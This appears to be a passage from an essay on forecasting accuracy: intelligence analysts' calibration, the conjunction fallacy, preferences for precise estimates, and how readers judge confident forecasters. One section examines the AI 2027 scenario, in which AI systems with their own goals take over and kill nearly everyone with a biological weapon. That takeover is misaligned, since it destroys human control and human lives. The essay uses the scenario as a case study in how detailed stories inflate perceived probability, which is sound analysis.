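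Mandel and Barnes collected every judgment the division made between March 2005 and December 2011. They narrowed these down in stages:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a recorded number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by a single analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

The final set had a Brier score of 0.074. The analysts put 94% of events on the correct side of 50%. For a random pair of events, one that happened and one that did not, there is about a 94% chance that the analysts gave the higher probability to the one that happened. That chance was 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior ones. Calibration was also good, with an error of 0.016.

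The analysts' limited miscalibration came mainly from underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that the cause is a professional norm of caution, since analysts have to defend their judgments to managers and clients, and a confident mistake is embarrassing. Even so, the analysts gave few forecasts between 40% and 60%.

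To correct the underconfidence, Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

If a is greater than 1, this moves probabilities away from 50%. The best value for these forecasts was 2.2, which turns 60% into 71% and 75% into 92%. With that value, the typical gap between probability and frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. Discrimination does not change, so the Brier score would fall only from 0.074 to about 0.060.

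An agency would probably want to keep its original nine values. Rounding the corrected numbers to the nearest of these worked almost as well, leaving a gap of 4.6 points, but it turned every 90% into 100% and every 10% into 0%. Few analysts would want to call an event certain when they had judged it "almost certain". Mandel and Barnes also tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records. Clients who have learned to treat a cautious agency's forecasts as more certain than stated would also be correcting numbers that had already been corrected.

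In a later, larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts. They could convert the probability words into numbers for 2,013 of them, and these again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. The other 1,609, or 44%, were too imprecise to convert.

### Why the verdicts differ

The three studies with comparable figures differ less on calibration than their headlines suggest. The last row of the table gives discrimination as a share of the uncertainty term, so a perfect forecaster would score 100%.

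| | Lehner and colleagues | Stastny and Lehner | Mandel and Barnes, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the numbers | Readers | Readers | Analysts and their managers |
| Forecasts scored | 187 | 99 | 1,514 |
| Calibration error | 0.018 | 0.097 | 0.016 |
| Share of uncertainty explained | 28% | about 15% | 76% |

One reason for the gap in the last row is that the Canadian scores are based on the analysts' own numbers, while the American scores are based on how readers interpreted the analysts' words. As with the Yugoslav estimate, the same words can get very different scores depending on who reads them. The Canadian clients never saw the numbers, so the forecasts they took from the words may have been much less accurate than 0.074 suggests. The larger Canadian study has the same limitation, because it used a fixed translation of "likely" regardless of how each client read the word.

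The researchers also differed in which forecasts they discarded. In the first Canadian study, they dropped 372 forecasts because wording such as "could" or "might" was too loose to be given a number. They dropped another 381 that had no clear outcome, usually because the event was badly defined and the evidence was mixed. Analysts probably write "could" most often when they are least sure, and mixed evidence often means that a forecast was partly wrong, so dropping both kinds is likely to make the analysts look more accurate than they were. In the prediction market study, the researchers rewrote vague events instead of dropping them, and only two of their 105 questions could not be resolved.

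Mandel and Barnes tested how much this matters. Giving the loosely worded forecasts a probability of 50% raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097, and giving partial or uncertain outcomes a value between 0 and 1 raised it to 0.090. Both are still good scores. The problem is more serious in the larger study, where nearly half of the forecasts were uncodable. If the clear forecasts there also scored 0.074 and the rest counted as 50%, the average would be about 0.15. According to *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the analysts would still have done much better than various guessing strategies. But counting "could" as 50% is generous, since a reader who takes the word to mean 20% or 80% may score worse than one who assumes 50%.

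The Canadian questions may also have been easier. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, observe that 96% of the forecasts in the first study looked less than a year ahead, and that more than half scored 0 or 0.01, where 0 is perfect. Experts classified 55% of the questions as "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers ask, "Harder than what?" The experts also classified them afterwards, when an event that didn't happen can seem to have been unlikely all along. Tetlock and Mellers add that the best teams in their own tournament achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods, so the Canadian result is believable but not unique.

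Mandel and Barnes looked for signs of easy questions in the larger study and found none. The analysts did as well on key judgments, the conclusions that head a report, as on the rest. Their most certain forecasts, at 5% or below and 95% or above, discriminated less well than the others. If easy questions had produced the good results, one would expect the opposite. But these comparisons are all within one organisation's work, so they would not show whether most of its questions were easy by the standards of the American reports.

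## Why can a detailed forecast be less probable yet more convincing?

Intelligence reports are hard to score partly because they describe events loosely. More detail would make them easier to score but less likely to come true, because each added detail could turn out wrong. Even so, readers often find the more detailed forecast more believable.

### The conjunction rule

The probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability that either one happens:

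P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

This is the conjunction rule. It holds however closely the events are related, because every future that contains both A and B also contains B. As with the four-step invasion earlier, the chances of successive steps multiply. In this invented forecast about a tram line, each detail has an 80% chance if the earlier ones come true:

| Detail added | Chance that everything so far is true |
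|---|---|
| The council approves the budget in March | 80% |
| The builders finish by December | 64% |
| The line passes its first safety inspection | 51% |
| The tram opens the following spring | 41% |
| It carries 50,000 passengers a day in its first month | 33% |

Each detail has an 80% chance of being true, so a reader who checks them one at a time will find little to object to. But the chance that the whole forecast is true is only about one in three.

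An exact forecast can still be very probable. "The tram will carry at least one paying passenger before 2050" has clear resolution criteria and is nearly certain. A forecast becomes less probable when it rules out more futures, and a forecaster can describe an event clearly without ruling out more of them.

### Poland, floods and oil

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break the conjunction rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who campaigned on social issues as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although the second can't be more likely than the first, 85% of the students chose it.

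Forecasts produced the same pattern. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in the following year. That July they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. For each event, one group estimated its probability alone and another estimated the probability of the event together with a possible cause. The table gives geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating:

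| Who answered | Event | Event alone | Event with a cause | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | 3.1% | An earthquake in California |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | A Soviet invasion of Poland |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% | A dramatic rise in oil prices |

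The forecasters thought an invasion followed by a diplomatic rupture was more than three times as likely as a rupture for any reason. A government preparing for a crisis might well care whether the risk was 1 in 700 or 1 in 200.

Tversky and Kahneman think people were influenced by the answer to an easier question, namely how likely a rupture would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland. That probability is much higher, and it raised people's estimates of both events happening.

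A more charitable explanation is that people learned something useful from the longer version. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Perhaps those who read only about the rupture had overlooked Poland, and their estimate was too low. But Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so a Soviet invasion was hardly a new idea to professional analysts. People also make the error when they see both versions. In October 1980, 93 people ranked the likelihood of possible results for the tennis champion Björn Borg if he reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

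Only some details make a forecast more convincing. When Tversky and Kahneman described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule that adding a detail cannot make a statement more probable. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the age and the heart attack referred to two different men. So a detail is convincing when it supplies a cause or fits what readers already believe. This is awkward for honest forecasters, who need to mention causes to explain their reasoning.

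### Did people misunderstand the question?

The main objection to these experiments is that people may have given a sensible answer to a different question. If someone offers you "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" as alternatives, you might reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% of 75 students still rated the longer statement as more likely. They also gave physicians similar problems about patients' symptoms, and on average 91% broke the rule. Of the 62 physicians they asked about their assumptions, 60 said they had assumed that the patient could have other symptoms besides the one named.

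Other researchers used bets, since a bet on two events can't be worth more than a bet on one of them at the same stakes. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson designed the bets in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* to discourage the "not a feminist" reading, but people still often made the error. Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) found the error just as common when people were betting, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, offering a bet reduced the error rate to 56%, so bets may help a little. Misreading the shorter statement does not seem to explain most of the effect.

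People might instead be judging how well a statement explains what they know. Being a feminist bank teller accounts for Linda's student politics better than being a bank teller does. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this explanation may have some merit for Linda, but it makes no sense for Borg, because the result of a final can't explain how he reached the final.

The error becomes less common when people count cases. When asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% did so. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig claimed that counting eliminates the error, which Kahneman disputed, so they ran a joint study with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman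 found that counting alone did not eliminate the error, but that in some conditions it disappeared once they also removed unrelated statements from the list. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). According to the entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* in FORRT's catalogue of replications, the error appeared again for Linda but not for a second character, James.

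The error is real, but its size depends heavily on the problem, and Tversky and Kahneman chose problems that would produce it. Readers of forecasts may be more prone to this error than these experiments suggest, because they usually see a detailed scenario without a shorter version to compare it with. When the two versions of the Linda problem were not shown together, people with advanced training in statistics did no better than people with none.

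### When a probability comes out too low

A brief description can make an event seem less likely than it is. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, the median answer was 13.4. For seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, it was only 4.7, although these include all the "ing" words. The ending "ing" brings examples to mind more easily than an "n" in sixth place.

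Tversky later developed this idea with the psychologist Derek Koehler in support theory. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, so the same event can get different probabilities under different descriptions. A description's support is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it:

Judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

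Unpacking a description means listing the possibilities it covers, which tends to increase its support. Suppose someone gives "the tram will open late" a support of 3 and "the tram will open on time" a support of 2. She will put the chance of a delay at 3/5, or 60%. If a colleague then mentions strikes, lawsuits and faulty signals, the support for a delay might rise to 5 and the probability to 5/7, or about 71%. The list may have corrected an oversight or made her too worried, and we can't tell which from the theory.

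Whether extra detail lowers the true probability depends on how the writer joins the details. "A strike *and* a lawsuit will delay the tram" is less probable than "the tram will be late". "A strike, a lawsuit *or* something else will delay the tram" is exactly as probable as "the tram will be late", even if it sounds more probable.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also give too low an answer, especially if the forecaster is cautious about each step. The Canadian intelligence analysts described earlier were underconfident, and correcting their forecasts for this would turn 80% into about 95%. That change would raise the chance of five steps all succeeding from 33% to 77%. A sceptic can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and modestly doubting each one. Forecasters also tend to forget that the probability of each step should assume that the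 earlier steps succeeded. If the council, the builders and the inspectors have all done their jobs on time, the project is probably well run, so the later steps are more likely to succeed too.

Another mistake is to treat one route to an outcome as the only route. Suppose the five-step plan for the tram has a 33% chance of succeeding, and if it fails there is still a 30% chance that the tram reaches 50,000 daily passengers some other way. The total chance is then 33% + 67% × 30%, or about 53%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios encourages this mistake. It makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

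### Preferring a narrow estimate that is wrong

Readers may also like detail for the better reason that it tells them more. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates in order of preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, which asked how many countries were in the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300" and learned that the correct answer was 159. Although only the wider range contained it, 90% preferred the narrower one.

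Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, people prefer the estimate with the smaller total penalty:

Penalty = |t − m| / g + a penalty for width, which grows with g

Here t is the true answer, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The first term measures the error relative to the precision of the estimate. It is 14/10, or 1.4, for "140–150", and 16/250, or about 0.06, for "50–300". The wider estimate does much better on this term, but people still consider it worse because it is so wide.

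This example is not a pure test, because someone who looked only at the midpoints of the two ranges would also choose the narrower one. Its midpoint, 145, misses the truth by 14, while the wider range's midpoint, 175, misses by 16. In an earlier experiment, participants imagined being a senator who receives estimates from two aides and later learns the truth, and said which aide they would rather consult in future. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, report that their model predicted the choices.

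If listeners want narrow estimates, speakers have a reason to supply them. In the 1997 paper, 43 people answered 42 general knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure contained the truth. Only 43% of the ranges did. The ranges were not significantly wider than those other people gave when told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. To be right 95% of the time, the median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward an informative estimate at once but have to wait to find out whether it was accurate. Listeners would have to wait years to check a forecast about the next decade.

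When Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer, those who knew little often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified. Some could avoid this when "don't know" was an option, but forecasters rarely publish that answer.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that such answers need not show overconfidence, because a good guess has to be narrow enough to be useful. That may excuse the speaker's answer, but a listener who takes a 95% range at face value will still be badly misled. Tversky and Kahneman doubt that a preference for informative statements fully explains the conjunction fallacy, because people also commit it when they bet. People can also choose an estimate because it is more useful without believing it.

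### Scenario writing and AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story about the near future. In it, AI systems learn to automate AI research during 2027, and within about a year they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, companies and governments keep racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading American company slows down and its systems turn out to share human goals.

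Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained why they wrote a story in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He thought many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. A concrete story gives critics something to disagree with and helps those who agree decide what to work on. It also reaches more people, because it feels more real than an abstract argument. The authors learned from writing it too, when they tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving the technical problems within a few months and couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

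Lifland concedes that vague claims are more likely to be true and that many of the story's details are unlikely on their own. For example, the authors had to give their AI systems particular goals, and he recalls thinking that those goals were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. But he also gives a good reason for including improbable events, which is that a story made up only of the most likely outcomes can be unrealistically uneventful. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the likelier option will never include such an event, even though the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

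Some of the details also matter less than they seem to. In the story, the AI systems use a biological weapon, but Lifland thinks that once such systems run everything, they could kill people in many ways. Doubting that they would use this weapon is therefore a weak reason to doubt the outcome. Doubts about the assumptions that lead to AI systems running everything matter more, because both endings depend on very rapid progress.

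A detailed scenario is harder to update than a percentage, because moving the story by a year means rewriting much of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI capabilities had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members expected the explosion later, and Alexander suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Anyone who knows only the title will think the team was more committed to 2027 than it was.

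Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But they object to using scenarios as the main way of judging probability, because a coherent story gives an illusion of insight. They distrust the feeling of reality that Lifland values in a story. *AI 2027* includes some precautions. It was published with numerical forecasts alongside the story, and it has two endings, partly out of concern that one would look too confident.

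In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) complains that 193 pages of supporting research make guesses look like rigorous forecasts. His example is an estimate of how long it would take to get from an AI that codes better than any human to one that is also a better researcher. The estimate lists four possibilities, with probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, and gives a number of years for each. Lunt suspects that the percentages are close to 25% only because there are four options. He compares the estimate to someone who claims to be "highly uncertain" about when he will die but names a date in 2073, down to the second.

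This criticism applies more to apparent rigour than to storytelling, and it is only partly fair. A probability based on judgment can still contain information, as the Good Judgment Project's forecasts did. But those forecasters answered questions that closed within months, so people could use their record to judge how far to trust them. Nobody has a comparable record on the arrival of superhuman researchers. Lunt also objects that each link in a long chain of reasoning adds uncertainty until the conclusion is worthless. More uncertainty should widen the range of possible dates, but it doesn't show that the true date is late, and Lunt admits that the step he examined might take no time.

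Neither Lunt nor the authors measured whether the story made readers think its outcome more probable than the evidence warranted. The 1982 experiments give reason to worry that it did, though they used single sentences rather than a long narrative that included its reasoning. The detail did provoke the kind of disagreement the authors wanted. Lunt begins by quoting Alexander's hope that critics would write their own scenarios, then makes some twenty predictions for the end of 2027. The detail also gave people specific claims to grade as the dates passed.

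## How do readers judge forecasters who use words, numbers or high confidence?

Readers who like narrow estimates may also like the people who give them. Under the Brier score, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Readers may reward something else, and forecasters who need clients or promotion have to take that into account. Yates, Price and colleagues (1996) studied how the "consumers" of probability forecasts evaluate them, and found consistent differences from formal scoring rules. Consumers care a lot about whether a forecast was "correct", meaning on the right side of 50%. They also pay special attention to how extreme the probabilities are, want good explanations, and are influenced by how the information is displayed.

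### The confidence heuristic

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone had college students compare two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, giving probabilities that were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got about the same number right, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

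This preference can lead people to choose the worse forecaster. In an invented example, Clara and David each predict whether ten stocks will rise or fall, and each is right about seven. Clara always gives a 70% chance to the direction she favours, and David always gives 90%. Clara's Brier score is 0.21 and David's is 0.25. Lower scores are better, and someone who said 50% every time would also score 0.25. But a client who only counts correct calls will rate Clara and David equally, and may choose David because he sounds more knowledgeable.

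Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In their third experiment, the advisers' confidence affected how many correct judgments the students thought each had made. Students who enjoy thinking hard seemed to like the overconfident adviser more than other students did, so mental laziness is not an obvious explanation.

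The heuristic makes sense if forecasters are honest and well calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% has a better expected Brier score (0.09) than one who says 70% (0.21). *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) cites Keren and Teigen (2001) as suggesting another reason to like extreme probabilities, which is that they distinguish more sharply between the possible outcomes. For example, a forecast of a 90% chance of rain is much more useful for planning than a forecast of 55%.

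High confidence can mislead readers, because anyone can say 90% whether or not they forecast well. Sah and colleagues note that confidence and accuracy often go together, but that the link can be weak or absent. *Trust is a two way street*, a more recent paper on advice, calls the link weak to non-existent.

### Confidence when readers can check

Sah and colleagues studied when unjustified confidence backfires. Participants estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to ten-pound ranges. After making a first estimate, they saw which range an adviser favoured and how confident the adviser was, and could then revise. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture and so had better information. Participants earned lottery tickets for accuracy.

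The advisers were fictional, which let the researchers vary confidence and accuracy separately. In the first study, with 184 participants, confident advisers were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisers named the right band for five photographs in a row, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands each time. A second study, with 377 participants, also varied whether people learned how accurate the adviser had been. Some received this feedback free, some received none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. These are the average credibility ratings from the second study, where higher is better:

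| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free feedback, adviser always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Free feedback, adviser always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| No feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |

People rated the confident adviser lowest when they could see the errors. Without that information, they rated the confident adviser above the unconfident one, whether or not the advice was good. Confidence affected people's estimates more than their ratings. Without feedback, participants moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. With free feedback, the adviser's accuracy strongly affected how far they moved, and confidence had no significant effect.

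People were also less likely to check confident advisers. When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of the people with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Checking seems less necessary when an adviser claims to be 95% sure, so people are least likely to catch the advisers who are overconfident.

These results fit with Price and Stone's if their students found the record hard to judge. Five confident misses in a row are much easier to notice than the fact that someone who says 90% is right only 70% of the time, especially across 24 stocks. Forecasts about the next decade are like the condition without feedback, because nobody can check them until long after readers have decided whom to believe.

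### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) distinguish between advisers who are unsure of themselves and advisers who confidently state that the outcome is uncertain. They argue that the many forecasters who conclude they have to sound certain to be heard are confusing the two. They separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Most of the studies asked people to predict sports results.

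In a typical study, participants forecast the day's baseball games for a bonus, with advice from a different person for each game. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from well-calibrated betting markets. They varied whether the adviser began with "I am not sure, but", and independently varied whether the advice itself was certain or uncertain. Participants then rated how knowledgeable, credible and persuasive each adviser was. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an academic who makes population projections for local councils, quotes the results at length:

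| Adviser's wording | Rating compared with a flat statement that the team will win |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Better |
| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Better |
| "I am 57% confident that …" | The same |
| "The team will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am not sure, but …" | Worse |

People also accepted ranges, such as a forecast that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points. When they had to choose, well over 80% picked an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who stated predictions as certain.

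According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), people minded hearing that a team would "probably" win but not that it was "more likely to win", which is just as vague. One possible explanation is that "more likely" describes the game, while "probably" sounds like the adviser hedging. The title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) suggests a similar difference between claims of certainty that describe the speaker and those that describe the world. A forecaster who wants readers' trust should apparently write "there is about a 60% chance" without adding that they are unsure.

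These findings conflict less with the confidence heuristic than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and students preferred the adviser who gave more extreme ones. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared a probability with a prediction that expressed no uncertainty. Readers can prefer probabilities to such predictions and still prefer 90% to 60%. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's studies, the preference for uncertain advice grew when the stated probability was higher.

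The baseball setting may also have made uncertain advice look better. Baseball fans know that a slight favourite often loses, so they can tell that an adviser who says flatly that the team "will win" is claiming too much. Readers who know little about a subject may not notice when a forecaster does this. The blog's author asks whether people would prefer advice that is 95% certain to advice that is 100% certain, and suggests that complete certainty may lack credibility.

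People can rate an adviser highly and still ignore the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured what people did, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People first made their own predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw a best guess, usually from a statistical model. In most of the studies, they chose whether to submit that guess or their own for a bonus. Some saw only the guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, for example a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the advice when it included a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on whether the advice was good or bad, or on whether people knew the adviser's past performance.

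This seems to conflict with Yaniv and Foster's finding that people prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. But their participants had to choose between the two, whereas here the range came with an exact best guess, so nobody had to give up detail to get it. The range can also show people that their own guess is unreasonable. Someone who predicted 70 points might keep that guess after seeing "45", but probably not after learning that even 60 would be high.

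### After the outcome

In the studies described so far, readers mostly judged forecasters without knowing the result, or after a run of results. In ordinary life, they often know only one outcome. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election and the candidate loses, many people will say the forecaster was wrong. Yates and colleagues found that people emphasize categorical correctness, which would lead to this verdict.

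One miss on a 70% forecast gives readers reason to think slightly less of the forecaster, but not to dismiss them. Suppose a reader thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, or overconfident, so that they happen only 50% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the forecaster is calibrated falls from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. After one success, it rises to 58%.

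Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark studied how wording affects this loss of credibility. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017) asked people to judge forecasts of a hazard, and to say whether to evacuate, before and after an apparent error, in which an "unlikely" event happened or a "likely" one did not. The error is only apparent because, as Jenkins, Harris and Lark point out in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. Before the outcome, it made no difference whether the forecast used words, numbers or both. After an unlikely event happened, people found forecasters more credible if they had used numbers than if they had said "unlikely". A range of 10–30% worked as well as an exact 20%, so the benefit did not come only from looking precise. When a likely event did not happen, forecasters who had said "likely"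 were no less credible than those who had used a number.

Some researchers took this as a practical reason to prefer numbers. But nearly all of the evidence came from low-probability events that happened, which calibrated forecasters should see only occasionally. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also tested the other combinations of forecast and outcome. Participants imagined a financial adviser telling them that a company's stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had about a 20% or a 70% chance of doing so. They then imagined following the forecast by buying the stock if the probability was high and not buying it if it was low. After learning whether the stock rose or fell, they rated the forecast's accuracy, the adviser's share of the credit or blame, and their future trust in the adviser. Collins and Mandel combined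 the three ratings into one credibility score.

The first experiment had 258 participants and the second had 601, with the numbers changed to 25% and 75%. The table gives the gap in credibility between numbers and words, measured in standard deviations:

| Forecast of a rise | What the stock did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | Rose | Numbers ahead by 0.96 | Numbers ahead by 0.80 |
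| Low probability | Fell | Words ahead by 0.80 | Words ahead by 0.46 |
| High probability | Rose or fell | No significant difference | No significant difference |

So advisers who used numbers lost less credibility after a bad result, but they also gained less after a good one. Whether the forecast seemed right mattered much more than its format. In the second experiment, advisers averaged 5.50 when the more probable outcome happened and 2.61 when it did not.

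Collins and Mandel attribute the pattern to directionality, described earlier. "Unlikely" sounds more clearly like advice not to buy than "a 20% chance" does, and people judge the adviser by whether the implied advice would have made them money. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both sound like advice to buy, so the wording makes little difference.

The pattern appeared in both experiments, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. Collins and Mandel asked how clearly each forecast conveyed a recommendation. In their results section, they write that the low number conveyed one more clearly than "unlikely", but in their discussion they write the reverse, which is what the theory predicts. They also report that objective accuracy no longer predicted credibility once they controlled for implied recommendations. But every number in the second experiment was 25% or 75%, so the error could only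 be 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the outcome. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether readers give more credit for a 90% forecast than for a 60% one when the event happens.

The case for numbers rests on what readers learn from them, since the results don't support telling forecasters that numbers will protect their reputations. If an adviser who says "unlikely" is right 80% of the time, the first experiment's gaps imply that words would give her more credibility on average, by about 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.96, or 0.45 standard deviations. If she is right 75% of the time, the second experiment's gaps imply an advantage of about 0.15 standard deviations. These are rough estimates from one imaginary stock, and a single memorable failure may hurt a reputation more than several quiet successes help it.

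### Why speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

People prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers, a pattern Erev and Cohen (1990) called the "preference paradox". For example, a patient may want a percentage from her surgeon, then tell her family that the operation will "probably be fine".

The two preferences are compatible because speakers and listeners have different problems. A speaker has to produce the forecast and may have to defend it later, and words make both easier. A listener has to decide what to do, and vague words leave her to guess the probability. In Collins and Mandel's second experiment, people thought that numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the implied recommendation, while "unlikely" conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the probability.

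Listeners prefer numbers, but this gives forecasters little reason to supply them. Collins and Mandel found no general tendency to consider an adviser more credible for using numbers, and Jenkins and her colleagues found none before the outcome was known. A forecaster can therefore keep using words without obvious harm to her reputation, even though her readers have to guess how likely she thinks the event is.

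### Claiming success and escaping blame

Vague wording also lets a forecaster reinterpret a forecast once the result is known. Suppose a consultant writes that a new tram line "could face serious disruption". She can say that she warned everyone if it opens six months late, or that she only called disruption possible if it opens on time. If there is a two-week strike, she can decide whether that was "serious". She could make a hundred such forecasts without having to admit a mistake. A rival who gives a 30% chance that the line will open after 30 June can't reinterpret his forecast this way. If the line opens late, people may wrongly say that he failed to predict it.

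The consultant's advantage depends mainly on having predicted a vague event. In the stock experiments, the adviser who said "unlikely" was vague only about the probability. The stock clearly rose, and people judged her more harshly than the adviser who gave a number. Mandel had earlier cited Jenkins's results to question whether probability words shield intelligence agencies from blame, and he and Collins found the same thing on that narrower point. However, much of the value of vague language is that forecasters can use it to defend themselves afterwards, and the imaginary adviser had no chance to do so.

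Forecasters who give honest numbers have a different defence. Someone who gave an event a 20% chance can point to her record on other 20% forecasts. She needs a good record to do this, so forecasters who expect to look bad have the strongest reason to stay vague. She also needs an audience willing to look at more than one outcome. A moderate probability offers some protection even without a record. In Sah's experiment, the adviser who was always wrong but unconfident kept more credibility than the one who was always wrong and confident.

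### Effects on decisions

A forecaster's reputation matters less than whether the forecast leads to a better decision. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested how numbers affect decisions in survey experiments with national security professionals. They were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, when assessments used numbers than when they were vague. Officials have long worried that exact probabilities would instead make leaders overconfident, because a number looks scientific.

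This is good evidence against the worry that numbers make leaders reckless. It doesn't show that their decisions were better, because caution can also do harm. For example, a commander who waits for more intelligence may miss the only chance to rescue a hostage.

When the professionals assessed probabilities themselves, however, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among those who performed worst. The small experiment by Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick described earlier found the opposite, but it used general knowledge questions and may have understated the overconfidence in numerical estimates. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser think training may correct the problem.

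An agency might therefore gain from giving decision makers numbers while doing more to train and check its analysts. If its analysts switched to words, their overconfidence would be harder to detect, and readers would still have to decide how much risk to take.

Decision makers rarely see a probability on its own. An intelligence report also describes causes and motives, and the forecast consumers Yates and colleagues studied wanted good explanations as well as correct forecasts. Explanations seem to have helped some readers in the prediction market study, but they can also make an improbable story convincing. Including a numerical probability at least lets readers see whether the author thinks the story has a 20% or an 80% chance of coming true.

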